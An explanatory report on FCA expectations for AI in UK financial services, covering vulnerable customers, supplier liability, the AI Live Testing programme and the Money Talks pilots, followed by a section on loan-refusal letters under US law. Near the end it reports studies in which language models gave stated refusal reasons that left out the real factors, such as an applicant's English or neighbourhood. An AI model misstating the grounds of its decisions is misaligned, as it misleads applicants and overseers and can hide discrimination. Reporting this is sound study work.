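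Terminally ill customers who paid £78.90 unnecessarily would be harder to find, because their conversations contained the standard figure and the bank may never have learned of their illness. The bank could write to everyone who paid the charge during that period, explain the waiver and invite claims.

### Failures that fall on vulnerable customers

The FCA describes customers as vulnerable if their personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. The causes include poor health, a recent bereavement, low savings and difficulty with numbers, so the term covers about half of UK adults. A bank that checks only whether vulnerable customers do worse than others could miss a serious failure affecting a small group of them.

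Suppose half the bank's customers are vulnerable. The assistant fails every terminally ill customer and 1% of everybody else. Terminally ill people make up 0.2% of all customers, and therefore 0.4% of vulnerable ones. The failure rate among vulnerable customers is

$$0.004 \times 1 + 0.996 \times 0.01 = 0.014$$

or 1.4%, compared with 1% among the rest. In samples of 1,500 customers from each half, the bank would expect about 21 failures and 15. A difference of six could easily arise by chance, so the bank might conclude that the assistant treated both halves alike.

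The bank would do better to choose its groups based on the product's terms. The waiver gives terminally ill customers a right that others lack, so the bank should test the assistant's answers to them separately. Recently bereaved customers might need a separate test too, if the bank has special rules for closing a dead relative's account.

Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* warns that a firm's AI tool may contain biases or assumptions that harm one part of its target market. But Linklaters reports that the FCA praised the use of an AI tool to search recorded calls for signs that a customer might be vulnerable. The savings bank could search its assistant's conversations in the same way. If the search found 2,000 conversations a year that mentioned serious illness, staff spending two minutes on each could read them in about 67 hours. The bank would need to comply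 with data protection law, which is stricter about health information.

Such a search would miss customers who asked about the charge without mentioning their diagnosis. These customers are one reason to monitor how many people receive the waiver and to mention it in every answer about early withdrawal. Mentioning it takes almost no effort, so a bank that left it out would struggle to defend the resulting failures by pointing to a low overall failure rate.

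### The examples of October 2026

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement in firms' use of AI. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws them from discussions with industry, its supervision of firms and its AI Lab, which includes a live testing programme. In an FCA blog post earlier that year, also titled *AI in financial services*, Smith had promised examples on questions such as how firms oversee AI, test models, monitor outcomes, treat vulnerable customers fairly and explain decisions.

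According to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the examples cover three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the examples deal with testing results across customer groups, assigning responsibility and preparing for disruption. The FCA also says firms remain responsible for AI services supplied by others.

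The examples introduce no new requirements, so they do not set a binding maximum failure rate or oblige firms to give every customer the same answer in the same words. The bank still has to judge its assistant by the Duty's existing standard.

For the savings assistant, testing across groups means reporting results for terminally ill customers separately from the overall figure. Assigning responsibility could mean naming one manager who decides how many false charges the bank will tolerate and who can switch the assistant off. Without such a manager, the technology and complaints teams might each assume that the other was catching errors.

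Firms have to keep monitoring their models after launch. The law firm TLT's briefing *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* recommends watching live systems for drift, declining performance and unusual results, partly because models change continuously and use material that the firms using them did not create.

Resilience concerns what happens when the assistant stops working. Existing rules require banks to decide how long customers could tolerate a disruption to an important service, and to be able to stay within that limit. This is the closest the rules come to a numerical threshold, but each firm sets its own. The limit also covers only interruptions, so an assistant could wrongly tell every customer that withdrawal cost £320 and still have no downtime. The bank could adopt a similar limit for wrong answers, for example by switching the assistant off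 if staff find more than a set number of false charges in a week. Customers would then need a calculator, a page of approved text or a member of staff instead.

Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision, so it advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and prepare evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports similar warnings from lawyers about failings the FCA has detected at more than 200 financial companies.

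### Responsibility for a supplier's model

A bank that rents a language model cannot pass its duties on to the supplier. Under the Handbook's outsourcing rules, a firm that outsources a critical or important function remains fully responsible for meeting its regulatory obligations. Even if the savings assistant is not such a function, the Duty still applies to the bank because it is the firm communicating with customers. The Duty does not apply to model developers that the FCA does not regulate.

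The bank's contract with its model supplier may promise the bank much less than the bank owes its customers. Suppose the supplier promises that the model will be available 99.9% of the time but promises nothing about its answers. If the model is always available but misstates 1,000 charges, the supplier has kept that promise. The bank must pay for any compensation and corrections itself, unless it can show that the supplier broke another term, such as a promise to use reasonable skill and care. The model's mistakes alone may not prove a breach because, as Freeths explained, uncertainty is part of how a language model works.

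Suppliers have practical reasons not to guarantee particular answers. The model's developer does not write the bank's instructions, maintain its list of charges or know what its customers will ask. The possible losses are also large compared with the price. If the developer charges a penny per answer, a million answers bring in £10,000. If 1,000 of them are wrong and each costs a customer £150, customers lose £150,000 in total.

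Many firms also buy an assistant from a company that rents the model from a developer, which may rent servers from someone else. The company that builds the assistant controls its instructions and rule layer, so it could reasonably promise more than the developer. For instance, it could agree that the bank pays only after the assistant passes the bank's tests. But it will hesitate to accept liability for a fault in the model if it cannot recover the money from the developer.

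The bank can still ask each supplier to commit to things the supplier controls. The model's developer could keep a dated version available for a fixed period, give notice of changes, and help investigate serious errors. The company that builds the assistant could provide complete logs and let the bank run its own tests. These terms would help the bank meet the Duty, but they would not entitle it to compensation for every wrong answer. The bank has to reduce the remaining risk with its own software and staff, and set money aside to compensate customers.

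The bank also needs to be able to change model suppliers. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports that the October examples identify a risk of firms depending too heavily on their suppliers. If the savings assistant works with only one company's model, the bank may have to choose between a faulty assistant and none. Keeping the charge calculation and the waiver text in the bank's own code would make it easier to change models, though the bank would still have to test the new one.

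In June 2025, the FCA and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, reported that firms were worried about who would be accountable when a supplier's tool made automated decisions affecting customers. According to Ropes & Gray, some firms had held back from using such tools because they were unsure how the rules on senior managers would apply.

### AI agents and the limits of the FCA's remit

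On 24 November 2026, the FCA published expectations for AI agents. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that firms must communicate transparently with customers.

Transparency matters more when the assistant can act, because some actions are hard to undo. If the savings assistant can close the account, a customer who only wanted to know the charge could lose the rest of the year's fixed rate. The bank could reduce this risk by having its code display the amount, the charge and the waiver, and wait for the customer to confirm before the assistant acts. This would slow the transaction slightly, but the Duty does not require every transaction to be as fast as possible.

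Customers may also use their own AI agents. EconoTimes reports that in an FCA-commissioned survey of 5,026 consumers in April 2026, one in five thought they would use a tool that acts on its own within limits they set, if one were available. If a customer's agent misread a correct answer from the bank's assistant and closed the account, it would be unclear who was responsible. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, discussed such agents in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), a speech on the day the FCA released its examples. According to EconoTimes, she said the FCA would work with industry, other regulators and leading AI developers on a framework for agents' identity, the authority customers give them, how they carry out transactions and who is accountable. The FCA has not set a deadline for the framework.

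A customer's protection can therefore depend on which chatbot they ask. The Duty applies if the bank's own assistant quotes £320, but the FCA says a general-purpose chatbot that gives the same figure is outside its remit. In the April survey, only 40% correctly said there was no formal route for recourse after a general-purpose tool gave advice about investments. Rusu asked the developers of such tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information. She also said that firms' reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses, which could alert the FCA to a fault in a model that several banks use.

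### Whether rules about outcomes are enough

The FCA considers its existing rules adequate. It told Parliament's Treasury Committee in 2025 that its approach was technology-neutral and focused on outcomes, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. On its website, the FCA says it does not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI, because it wants firms to be free to adapt as the technology changes.

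The savings example supports part of this argument. A universal limit of one wrong answer in 1,000 would treat large and small mistakes alike and, because it is an average, could hide failures concentrated in a small group. Firms could also improve their reported rates by choosing easier questions or counting repeated runs as separate tests. The Duty's more general standard allows the FCA to consider who was harmed, how badly, and whether the firm could have prevented the harm.

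However, this flexibility leaves firms to work out what the FCA will accept. Latham & Watkins reports that firms welcomed the FCA's decision not to write AI-specific rules but found it hard to apply the existing ones to new situations. Firms also have to consider other bodies, and Addleshaw Goddard counts five that produced material relevant to AI in financial services within 18 months, each with its own mandate and legal tools. A large bank can pay lawyers to reconcile all this material, but a small firm may give up on a useful assistant or launch one without understanding the risk.

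In January 2026, the Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' approach as "wait and see". It recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on what senior managers must do to show that they have controlled the risks.

The financial industry disagreed about what that guidance should look like. *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, a submission from the financial and professional services body TheCityUK, reported that members wanted more clarity on particular uses of AI, especially where unregulated technology companies were involved. Some favoured non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios, while others wanted the FCA to act only on clearly evidenced problems and feared that its clarifications would "harden into de facto prescriptive rules".

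The Mills Review, which the FCA launched in January and published on 6 July 2026, examined how AI could affect retail financial services up to 2030 and made seven recommendations. Freshfields (2026) reports that the review found the current framework a strong foundation, but expected the Consumer Duty and the rules on senior managers to come under growing pressure as AI systems began to act for firms and customers. The review called for a "disciplined and progressive" adaptation of the framework. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that the Duty and the senior managers' rules would remain unchanged, although the firm expected the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. The FCA would also review within three to six months which activities fall within its remit. Rusu said that by October the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its existing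 work.

The October examples met the Treasury Committee's deadline, but lawyers and consultants disagree about how useful they are. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone welcomed them in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass* and argued that insurers need different controls for different uses of AI. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, took the view that the examples do little to clarify what the FCA expects.

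The fear that examples will turn into rules has some basis in how the Duty works. A prudent firm would read its regulator's examples, so a bank that ignored one without a good reason would find its conduct harder to defend. If most banks then adopted the same practice, the FCA could reasonably expect it of the others, and the standard would have risen without any change to the Handbook.

It would help if the FCA's examples explained the reasoning behind the practices they recommend. For instance, the FCA could describe a bank whose assistant misstates a charge once in 1,000 conversations, and set out when it would object. It might accept the rate if the errors were small, affected all groups of customers equally and led to prompt refunds, but not if a few lines of code would have prevented them. Other firms could then apply that reasoning to their own products without treating one in 1,000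 as the permitted rate.

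## The FCA's live testing programme and its savings-guidance experiment

In October 2025, the FCA began AI Live Testing, a pilot programme in which it helps small groups of firms with particular AI systems before and during their launch to real customers.

### How live testing works

The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, from January 2026, set out who may join the programme. A firm must provide financial products, or AI models important to financial services. It must have a well-developed prototype that it plans to launch within a few months. It must also have identified the risks specific to its system, done some testing, and worked out how to measure those risks once customers are using the system. Uses in areas such as marketing or human resources may not qualify. Firms at an earlier stage can apply to the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, which offers computing power and synthetic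 data.

A panel of FCA staff chooses among the eligible applicants. It looks for a mix of large and small firms and considers how innovative each use is, so it might choose a more novel use over an ordinary savings assistant.

Each firm then works with the FCA's specialists and with Advai, a London company that tests AI systems. The programme has three phases.

| Phase | What happens | What this could mean for the savings assistant |
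|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The firm and the FCA discuss the system's purpose, design, oversight and main risks | They identify two risks: a wrong charge and a missing waiver |
| Framework validation | The FCA and Advai consider how well the firm's tests, guardrails and monitoring address those risks | They notice that the bank has no separate test for terminally ill customers |
| Testing and evaluation | The firm runs the system with customers and monitors the agreed risks, and both sides assess the findings | The bank counts wrong charges and the number of customers who receive the waiver |

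The firm runs the live testing itself, although the FCA may ask to see the firm's monitoring data. The terms set no pass mark. Testing lasts until there is enough data to fully assess the system's risks and benefits, which the FCA expects to take about six months.

Six months may be too short to learn much about a small group. If 50,000 customers a year ask the savings assistant about early withdrawal, only about 50 of those who ask in six months will be terminally ill.

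Firms also need safeguards during the test because the customers are real. The FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) gives the example of a lender that could limit the number of loans, add human oversight and have a clear procedure for stopping the system. The savings bank could start by sending one customer in 20 to the assistant and having code check every charge before it appears.

### The firms taking part

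The FCA named seven participants in the first group: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. Many of their systems were for retail customers. The uses included resolving debts, providing financial advice, handling complaints and helping people make better decisions about spending and saving.

The second group began testing in April 2026. The FCA (2026) listed its members as Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, UBS and Lloyds Banking Group, whose subsidiary Scottish Widows had been in the first group. The firms are testing support for investment decisions, explanations of credit scores, payments by AI agents, identity checks and money-laundering detection. Their systems include agents, small language models and neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with formal rules.

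Neither announcement explains how any firm limits variation in its system's answers, or gives a failure rate. The FCA treats what firms tell it as confidential and will seek approval before publishing such details.

The types of system offer only hints about predictability. A neurosymbolic system might check a model's answers against rules, as Amazon's product does, but it could also use rules for another purpose. A firm can run a small language model on its own servers, which would help it reproduce outputs exactly. For an agent that makes payments, paying the right amount to the right person every time matters more than the wording of its messages.

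### What firms found hard to measure

Before starting the programme, the FCA asked what was preventing firms from launching AI systems. Its *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) describes the 67 responses. Only 15 came from firms the FCA regulates, and the other 52 from technology companies, consultancies, universities, trade associations and others. Some of those 52 had a commercial interest in the subject, including Advai, which sells AI testing.

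Almost all respondents pointed out that AI systems can produce different results from identical inputs. They found it hard to decide how much testing was enough to show that a system worked as expected, and how closely to monitor it afterwards. Some warned that a model can behave very differently after launch than it did in tests.

They also didn't know what accuracy to aim for, such as 90% or 95%, or how the target should vary between uses. A fraud detector that is right 95% of the time could be very useful to an investigator who checks its warnings, but a savings assistant with the same accuracy would give 50,000 wrong answers in every million.

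A firm also needs to know how precise its score is. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Response to Financial Conduct Authority Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) points out that developers rarely report uncertainty intervals, and that risk is nearly impossible to quantify without them.

Technical teams often compare a system with the staff who already do the job. Respondents asked whether a system was ready to launch once it matched those staff or had to be much better. One firm said AI was expected to be perfect or nearly so, even when it would already do better than a person. A few respondents thought senior managers were holding back because they didn't know which "reasonable steps" would protect them.

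Models from outside suppliers were harder still to assess. A supplier may be unable or unwilling to disclose known biases or margins of error, and may keep updating a model without its users noticing. Some respondents said firms tended to use their own models for this reason.

Some respondents wanted the FCA to publish anonymised results from similar systems, so that the savings bank could see whether one wrong charge in 1,000 was unusual. Others thought firms should pay less attention to the model and more to its effects, such as which customers it accepts or refuses. The FCA promised to consider these suggestions, but its summary does not include the FCA's own views.

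In its proposal, the FCA had asked similar questions about how to judge whether a model was robust enough, which metrics to use, and what to do if a model's output was not robust or could not be explained.

### Using language models to simplify financial terms

FCA researchers had already tried to measure the quality of language models' answers. *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, May 2025) reports two pilot studies. The first used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to define 241 finance and economics terms in simple language. Both models were November 2023 versions, now three years old, so current models would probably do better.

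The researchers set the temperature to zero and tried three prompts. The first only asked for an explanation, the second gave more specific instructions, and the third added 20 examples. For each combination of model and prompt, two FCA employees rated the definitions from 1 to 5 on accuracy, absence of misinformation, absence of jargon, and the quality of the accompanying example.

Software also estimated how hard each definition was to read, using the Dale-Chall formula, which is based on sentence length and the number of difficult words. Another program estimated how similar each definition's meaning was to that of a definition written by a person.

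The table gives the reading score, where lower is easier, and the percentage of ratings that were 4 or 5. The human-written definitions had an average reading score of 7.52.

| Model and prompt | Reading score | Accuracy | No misinformation | No jargon | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, simple request | 7.00 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 72.9 | 93.9 |
| GPT-3.5, instructions | 6.84 | 96.3 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 98.3 |
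| GPT-3.5, instructions and examples | 6.58 | 92.9 | 96.5 | 83.6 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4, simple request | 5.20 | 94.4 | 100 | 94.4 | 98.3 |
| GPT-4, instructions | 4.97 | 82.2 | 95.8 | 86.5 | 91.9 |
| GPT-4, instructions and examples | 4.99 | 92.5 | 96.3 | 88.6 | 88.8 |

The best GPT-4 definitions were suitable for readers aged 9 or 10, compared with 14 to 16 for the human-written ones. Ahmed and colleagues report that over 90% of responses from both models scored 4 or 5 on all the criteria, but six of the 24 percentages in their annexes are below 90.

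The definitions that were easiest to read had the lowest accuracy ratings, perhaps partly because some reviewers were stricter than others. Ahmed and colleagues found no significant effect of the model or the prompt on accuracy when they allowed for differences between reviewers.

But simplicity did cause some of the mistakes. The researchers had told the models to write as if for an eight-year-old. One definition explained compound interest as multiplying "money fruit", which is easy to read but misrepresents how interest builds up. Another implied that the money on a debit card was magic.

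The automated scores predicted the human ratings poorly. An increase of 0.1 in similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the chance of a good accuracy rating by only 1.73 percentage points. Even this link may exist because the reviewers had also seen the human-written definitions. The reading score had no significant relationship with any of the ratings, including the one for jargon.

Ahmed and colleagues examined 49 cases where the two kinds of score clearly disagreed. In 15, reviewers liked a definition that the software scored as very different from the human-written one, and some of these were good explanations that took another approach. In 21, reviewers highly rated a definition that was harder to read than the original, perhaps because experts value precision more than most customers do.

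The researchers concluded that firms need both automated and human evaluation. Software can check the reading level of every reply, but a person who knows the subject is more likely to notice that a simple explanation is wrong. But several reviewers found it difficult to score consistently. Neither method can fully replace testing with consumers.

The pilot measured the quality of the definitions but did not compare repeated answers to the same prompt, so it does not show how much the models' answers varied.

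### A scripted chatbot for savings questions

The second pilot tested how guidance affected people's choices. In an online experiment, Ahmed and colleagues asked 9,305 UK adults to choose an account for an imaginary saver. This person already had emergency savings, could save £200 a month, did not need the money for a year and wanted the best interest rate without investing. The options were an easy access account, a fixed-term account, a cash ISA (a tax-free savings account) and a regular saver account, which was the right answer.

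The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. One saw a page of questions and answers written by people. Another saw the same page and could also open a chatbot called MoneyChatter. The third had only the chatbot.

MoneyChatter used replies that a language model had written in advance. The researchers had checked them for accuracy and relevance, adjusted the prompts and selected the best versions. Participants could choose from three follow-up questions but could not type their own.

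The table combines the first group's results with the estimated effects of the chatbot.

| | Page only | Page and chatbot | Chatbot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right account | 49% | 48% | 37% |
| Average score on five questions about savings | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| Understood the penalty for early withdrawal | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| Understood the tax-free allowance for interest | 75% | 75% | 69% |
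| Opened the chatbot | – | 58% | 74% |

Adding the chatbot to the page made no significant difference to people's choices. Replacing the page with the chatbot reduced the share who chose correctly by 12 percentage points.

MoneyChatter's output was bounded and exactly reproducible, and people had checked the text, so random variation could not have caused the worse choices. A bank could make its savings assistant completely predictable and still leave customers worse off than if they had read a web page.

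Part of the explanation is that 26% of the chatbot-only group never opened it and so saw no guidance at all. But this probably does not account for the whole difference. If those people had guessed among the four accounts, 25% of them would have been right. To reach 37% overall, the people who did open the chatbot would have needed a success rate of

$$\frac{0.37 - 0.26 \times 0.25}{0.74} = 0.41$$

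or 41%, which is still well below 49%. Ahmed and colleagues also looked at participants in the chatbot-only group who had asked at least one follow-up question, and only 40% of them chose correctly. These people had decided for themselves to ask more, so comparing them with the other groups is less reliable than comparing the randomly chosen groups.

The chatbot differed from the page in both wording and layout, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The researchers suspect that larger blocks of text made the chatbot less useful.

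Participants understood the early withdrawal penalty equally well with the page or the chatbot, but those with only the chatbot were much less likely to choose the right account. A bank relying on comprehension scores would have had little warning of this. A satisfaction survey could have misled it, because people offered the chatbot were more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future.

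These results come from one task with a clear right answer, and a live chatbot that answered people's own questions might do better or worse. Participants also had to use a desktop or laptop computer. The model's age probably matters less than in the first pilot, because the researchers had vetted the replies. *Money Talks* is research, not guidance to firms, but a bank could copy the method by randomly giving some customers the savings assistant and others a web page, then comparing how many in each group paid an avoidable withdrawal charge.

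### Whether taking part amounts to approval

The FCA describes AI Live Testing as exploratory. The programme does not include auditing or technical certification, and firms remain responsible for overseeing their own systems. The FCA can suspend a firm's participation at any time, and firms must discuss any substantial changes to their systems with the FCA.

The Royal Statistical Society supported the programme but warned that organisations might treat taking part as approval "in spite of disclaimers". It asked the FCA to state more explicitly that participation was not regulatory endorsement. The revised terms do not include such a statement.

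There seems to be a real risk that people will mistake participation for FCA approval. A firm that completes the programme will have discussed its risks with the FCA, had its testing plans reviewed, and assessed the results together with the regulator. Its board could easily conclude that the FCA was satisfied, and a supplier could use its participation to attract other customers. The FCA's proposal also offered firms "regulatory comfort", which is hard to distinguish from approval, but the revised terms refer instead to "regulatory steers and support".

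Where appropriate, the FCA can still give a firm individual guidance, or waive or modify a rule for it. Written guidance on how the savings bank's assistant should present the waiver would be much better evidence of the FCA's position than the bank's place in the programme.

The Society also asked who would be liable if a system caused losses during the programme. The revised terms require firms to have a way to address potential harm, but do not specify who would pay. Since the terms do not suspend the Consumer Duty, the bank would presumably remain responsible if its assistant misinformed a customer during a live test.

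Taking part could still help the bank show that it had acted prudently, especially if it had fixed the weaknesses that the FCA and Advai found. It would stop helping once the supplier replaced the model.

### What the FCA has published so far

By early December 2026, the FCA had published the names of the participants, the general uses they were testing and the feedback on its proposal. On 1 December, it updated its October examples of good practice, which draw partly on the programme. A separate FCA (2026) resource, launched in November, collects real examples of AI adoption in financial services.

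The main results are still to come. The FCA first planned to publish an evaluation report in spring 2026, then moved it to the end of that year. Its *FS25/5* (2025) page now gives the date as the first quarter of 2027.

In its original proposal, the FCA suggested that the report might cover the number of firms that applied and successfully tested their models, the types of model, their uses, their effect on markets and evidence of good outcomes for consumers. It did not mention the failure rates that firms measured or decided to accept, which would be more useful to a bank deciding whether its own assistant was ready.

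## A refused loan under US and EU law

When a lender uses language models to process applications, one misread figure can determine whether someone gets a loan. If the lender refuses, it has to explain why. US and EU law set different requirements for that explanation and for the system used to make the decision.

### One application, two readings

In this invented example, an applicant for a personal loan uploads three months of bank statements. A language model reads them and records the applicant's monthly income and debt payments. Ordinary code divides the payments by the income and refuses the loan if the result is above 36%. A second model then drafts the refusal letter. The lender uses the models only to read and write text, so neither model decides whether to lend.

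The applicant earns 2,950 a month, in dollars or euros, and pays 1,000 towards existing debts. If the first model reads the statements correctly, the code approves the loan. If the model swaps two digits and records an income of 2,590, the code refuses it:

$$\frac{1{,}000}{2{,}950} = 33.9\% \qquad \frac{1{,}000}{2{,}590} = 38.6\%$$

An auditor who reran the formula with the recorded income would get 38.6% every time. To find the mistake, the auditor would have to check that income against the bank statements.

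A misreading changes the decision only if it moves the income across 1,000/0.36, or about 2,778.

| True income | Recorded income | True ratio | Calculated ratio | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,950 | 2,590 | 33.9% | 38.6% | Wrongly refused |
| 4,520 | 4,250 | 22.1% | 23.5% | Still approved |
| 2,570 | 2,750 | 38.9% | 36.4% | Still refused |
| 2,690 | 2,960 | 37.2% | 33.8% | Wrongly approved |

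The applicant in the last row gets a loan that may be unaffordable but has no immediate reason to complain, so a lender that relied on complaints to find misreadings would mostly hear about the wrongful refusals.

Smaller differences can also change the decision. If the statements include an irregular bonus, the model might record an income of 2,850 in one run and 2,750 in another, depending on whether it counts the bonus. The ratios would be 35.1% and 36.4%, which is enough to change the decision. But Khatchadourian and Franco would count the two incomes as the same answer because they are within 5% of each other. A lender that tests its system for consistency should therefore compare the decisions as well as the figures.

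Current models vary when they interpret documents. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, an October 2026 study, 12 of 14 commercial deployments changed at least one label when they were sent identical prompts repeatedly. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 gave opposite assessments in two of five runs on the same day and answered in the other three that it could not determine the result. Finding a salary on a bank statement requires less judgement than those assessments, so the lender should expect fewer changes.

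### How often credit decisions change

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) measured changes in decisions on 32 real applications for home equity credit. Each model received five facts about the applicant's credit and had to approve the application, refuse it or refer it to a person. Han ran each application five times. In some set-ups, several copies of the model worked as a team of agents, and the last one made the decision.

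| Model and set-up | Runs that matched the usual decision | Usual decisions on the 32 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, one call, temperature zero | 100% | 32 approvals |
| Llama 3.2 3B, one call, default temperature | 86% | 32 approvals |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ten agents, default temperature | 62% | 19 refusals, 13 referrals |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 50 agents, default temperature | 74% | 30 refusals, 2 referrals |
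| Llama 3.1 8B, one call, default temperature | 89% | 31 approvals, 1 referral |

At temperature zero, the small model's decisions never varied between runs because it approved every applicant. A statistical credit model that Han built from the same data refused 12 of these applicants and referred 10. Adding agents changed the usual decision from approval to refusal or referral, even though the applications and the lending instructions stayed the same.

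These models are small. Larger commercial models were far more consistent on a separate set of 32 invented cases, some about credit. Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature zero departed from its usual decision in one of 320 runs, and Claude Opus 5 at its default settings did so in one of 960. The Opus departure turned a clear approval into a referral because of a single late payment. Han warns that one departure is too few to estimate a rate.

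Updating the model changed more decisions than repeating the same case did. Four releases of Claude Opus spanned 185 days. The first two agreed on all 32 invented cases, but the usual decision later changed on about three of them. Every change was towards caution, and the third and fourth releases differed in which cases changed.

Conventional credit models have the same problem. When Han refitted the statistical model with more data, its overall ability to rank applicants barely changed, but 23 of 1,937 decisions (1.2%) changed. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, below the refusal limit of 0.55, so a refusal became a referral. All 23 applicants' original risk estimates were within 0.0161 of a limit. The invented lender could therefore have staff check the income of anyone whose ratio is close to 36%.

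Changes to the prompt can have larger effects. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 mortgage applications that US lenders had refused. The applicant's finances were the same in both. One version described the original neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the other described a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the versions with a mostly White neighbourhood. Mistral 7B showed almost no difference.

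The models ran at temperature zero, so a lender that only repeated each prompt would have found nothing wrong. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably help and sometimes widened the gap. The invented lender's formula avoids this bias because it uses only income and debt. But the first model might still misread some groups' statements more often, for example if people in those groups are paid irregularly, so the lender should check the model's error rate for each group.

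The share of variation in decisions that comes from the applicant also differs between models. In the loan tests in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025), differences between applicants explained most of the explainable variation in the decisions of two Gemma models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters. Other variation in the study resembled the fluctuation that occurs when conditions stay the same.

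### The reasons a US lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses the loan, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that a lender can't meet this requirement by stating only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

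The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of these rules. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If one factor triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor. The 36% limit seems to work this way, so the letter should name the applicant's debt payments relative to income.

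The second model could draft any of the following reasons for the applicant whose income was misread.

| Reason in the letter | Did it decide the case? | What the applicant might do |
|---|---|---|
| "Your debt payments are too high relative to your income." | Yes | Try to pay off debts |
| "We recorded a monthly income of 2,590. Your debt payments are 38.6% of that, and our limit is 36%." | Yes | Notice the mistake and ask for a correction |
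| "Your credit history is too short." | No, the formula does not use it | Wait a year and apply again |
| "You did not meet our lending criteria." | Too vague to tell | Give up |

The first letter would probably satisfy Regulation B, even though the income was wrong. The lender did refuse the loan because of the ratio, and the official interpretation does not require it to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. But the applicant could not tell from this letter that the lender had misread their income. The second letter would reveal the mistake, and the lender could produce it with almost no extra work, since its code already has the figures.

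### Why a model may give the wrong reasons

The lender could produce the third letter if it gave the second model the whole application and asked it to explain the refusal. A short credit history is a common reason for refusing a loan, so the model might mention it without being given the code's calculations. Under the CFPB's interpretation, when a refusal is based on credit scoring, the stated reasons must relate only to factors the system scored and must include every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal.

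The risk is greater if a language model also makes the decision. Its explanation is also generated text and may leave out something that affected the outcome. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a model that rejected a loan application containing grammatical errors but approved one in flawless English with the same finances. The stated reasons mentioned only credit factors. In a related test of Gemma 3 12B, an automated search for hidden biases found gender bias in all five runs and English-proficiency bias in four.

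Agarwal and colleagues asked their models to choose from the nine standard reasons for refusal that US mortgage lenders report. Even when a model refused both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the original neighbourhood than for the mostly White one, which left the applicant more to fix before applying again. For Mistral 7B, which had almost no gap in its decisions, the difference in the number of reasons was significant in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and ethnic group.

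The models' reasons also matched the real lenders' reasons poorly. This suggests that a model cannot reliably work out from an application why somebody else refused it. It doesn't prove that the models misdescribed their own decisions, since the lenders had used different methods.

False reasons also undermine the purpose of the rule. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues, the duty to give reasons can discourage discrimination only if the stated reasons reflect the actual grounds for the decision. Otherwise a lender could refuse someone because of their race and give a harmless-sounding reason.

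The official interpretation has separate comments for scoring systems and for decisions by a person, and a language model that decides applications fits neither category neatly. The general duty to describe the factors "actually considered" still applies, so the lender would need evidence of what they were. The lender could change one fact at a time and see whether the decision changed. When Han did this with the statistical model, each of three changes turned a refusal into a referral, as expected from the stated reasons. With a language model, the lender would have to repeat each test many times, because a decision might also change by chance.

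It is easier to record the reason when the system makes the decision and give that reason to the model that drafts the letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from a credit model's estimated risk and a list of its most influential factors. The letter correctly stated that the risk was 70%, against a limit of 25%, and that the 48-month term was the strongest reason for the refusal. It matched every recorded value, direction and ranking that the researchers checked.

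That list was an estimate produced by SHAP, a method for dividing a model's prediction among its inputs. The invented lender does not need an estimate because its formula has only one condition. Its code could insert the ratio and the recorded income into the letter, and the language model could explain them in plain words.

### What remains of the US guidance

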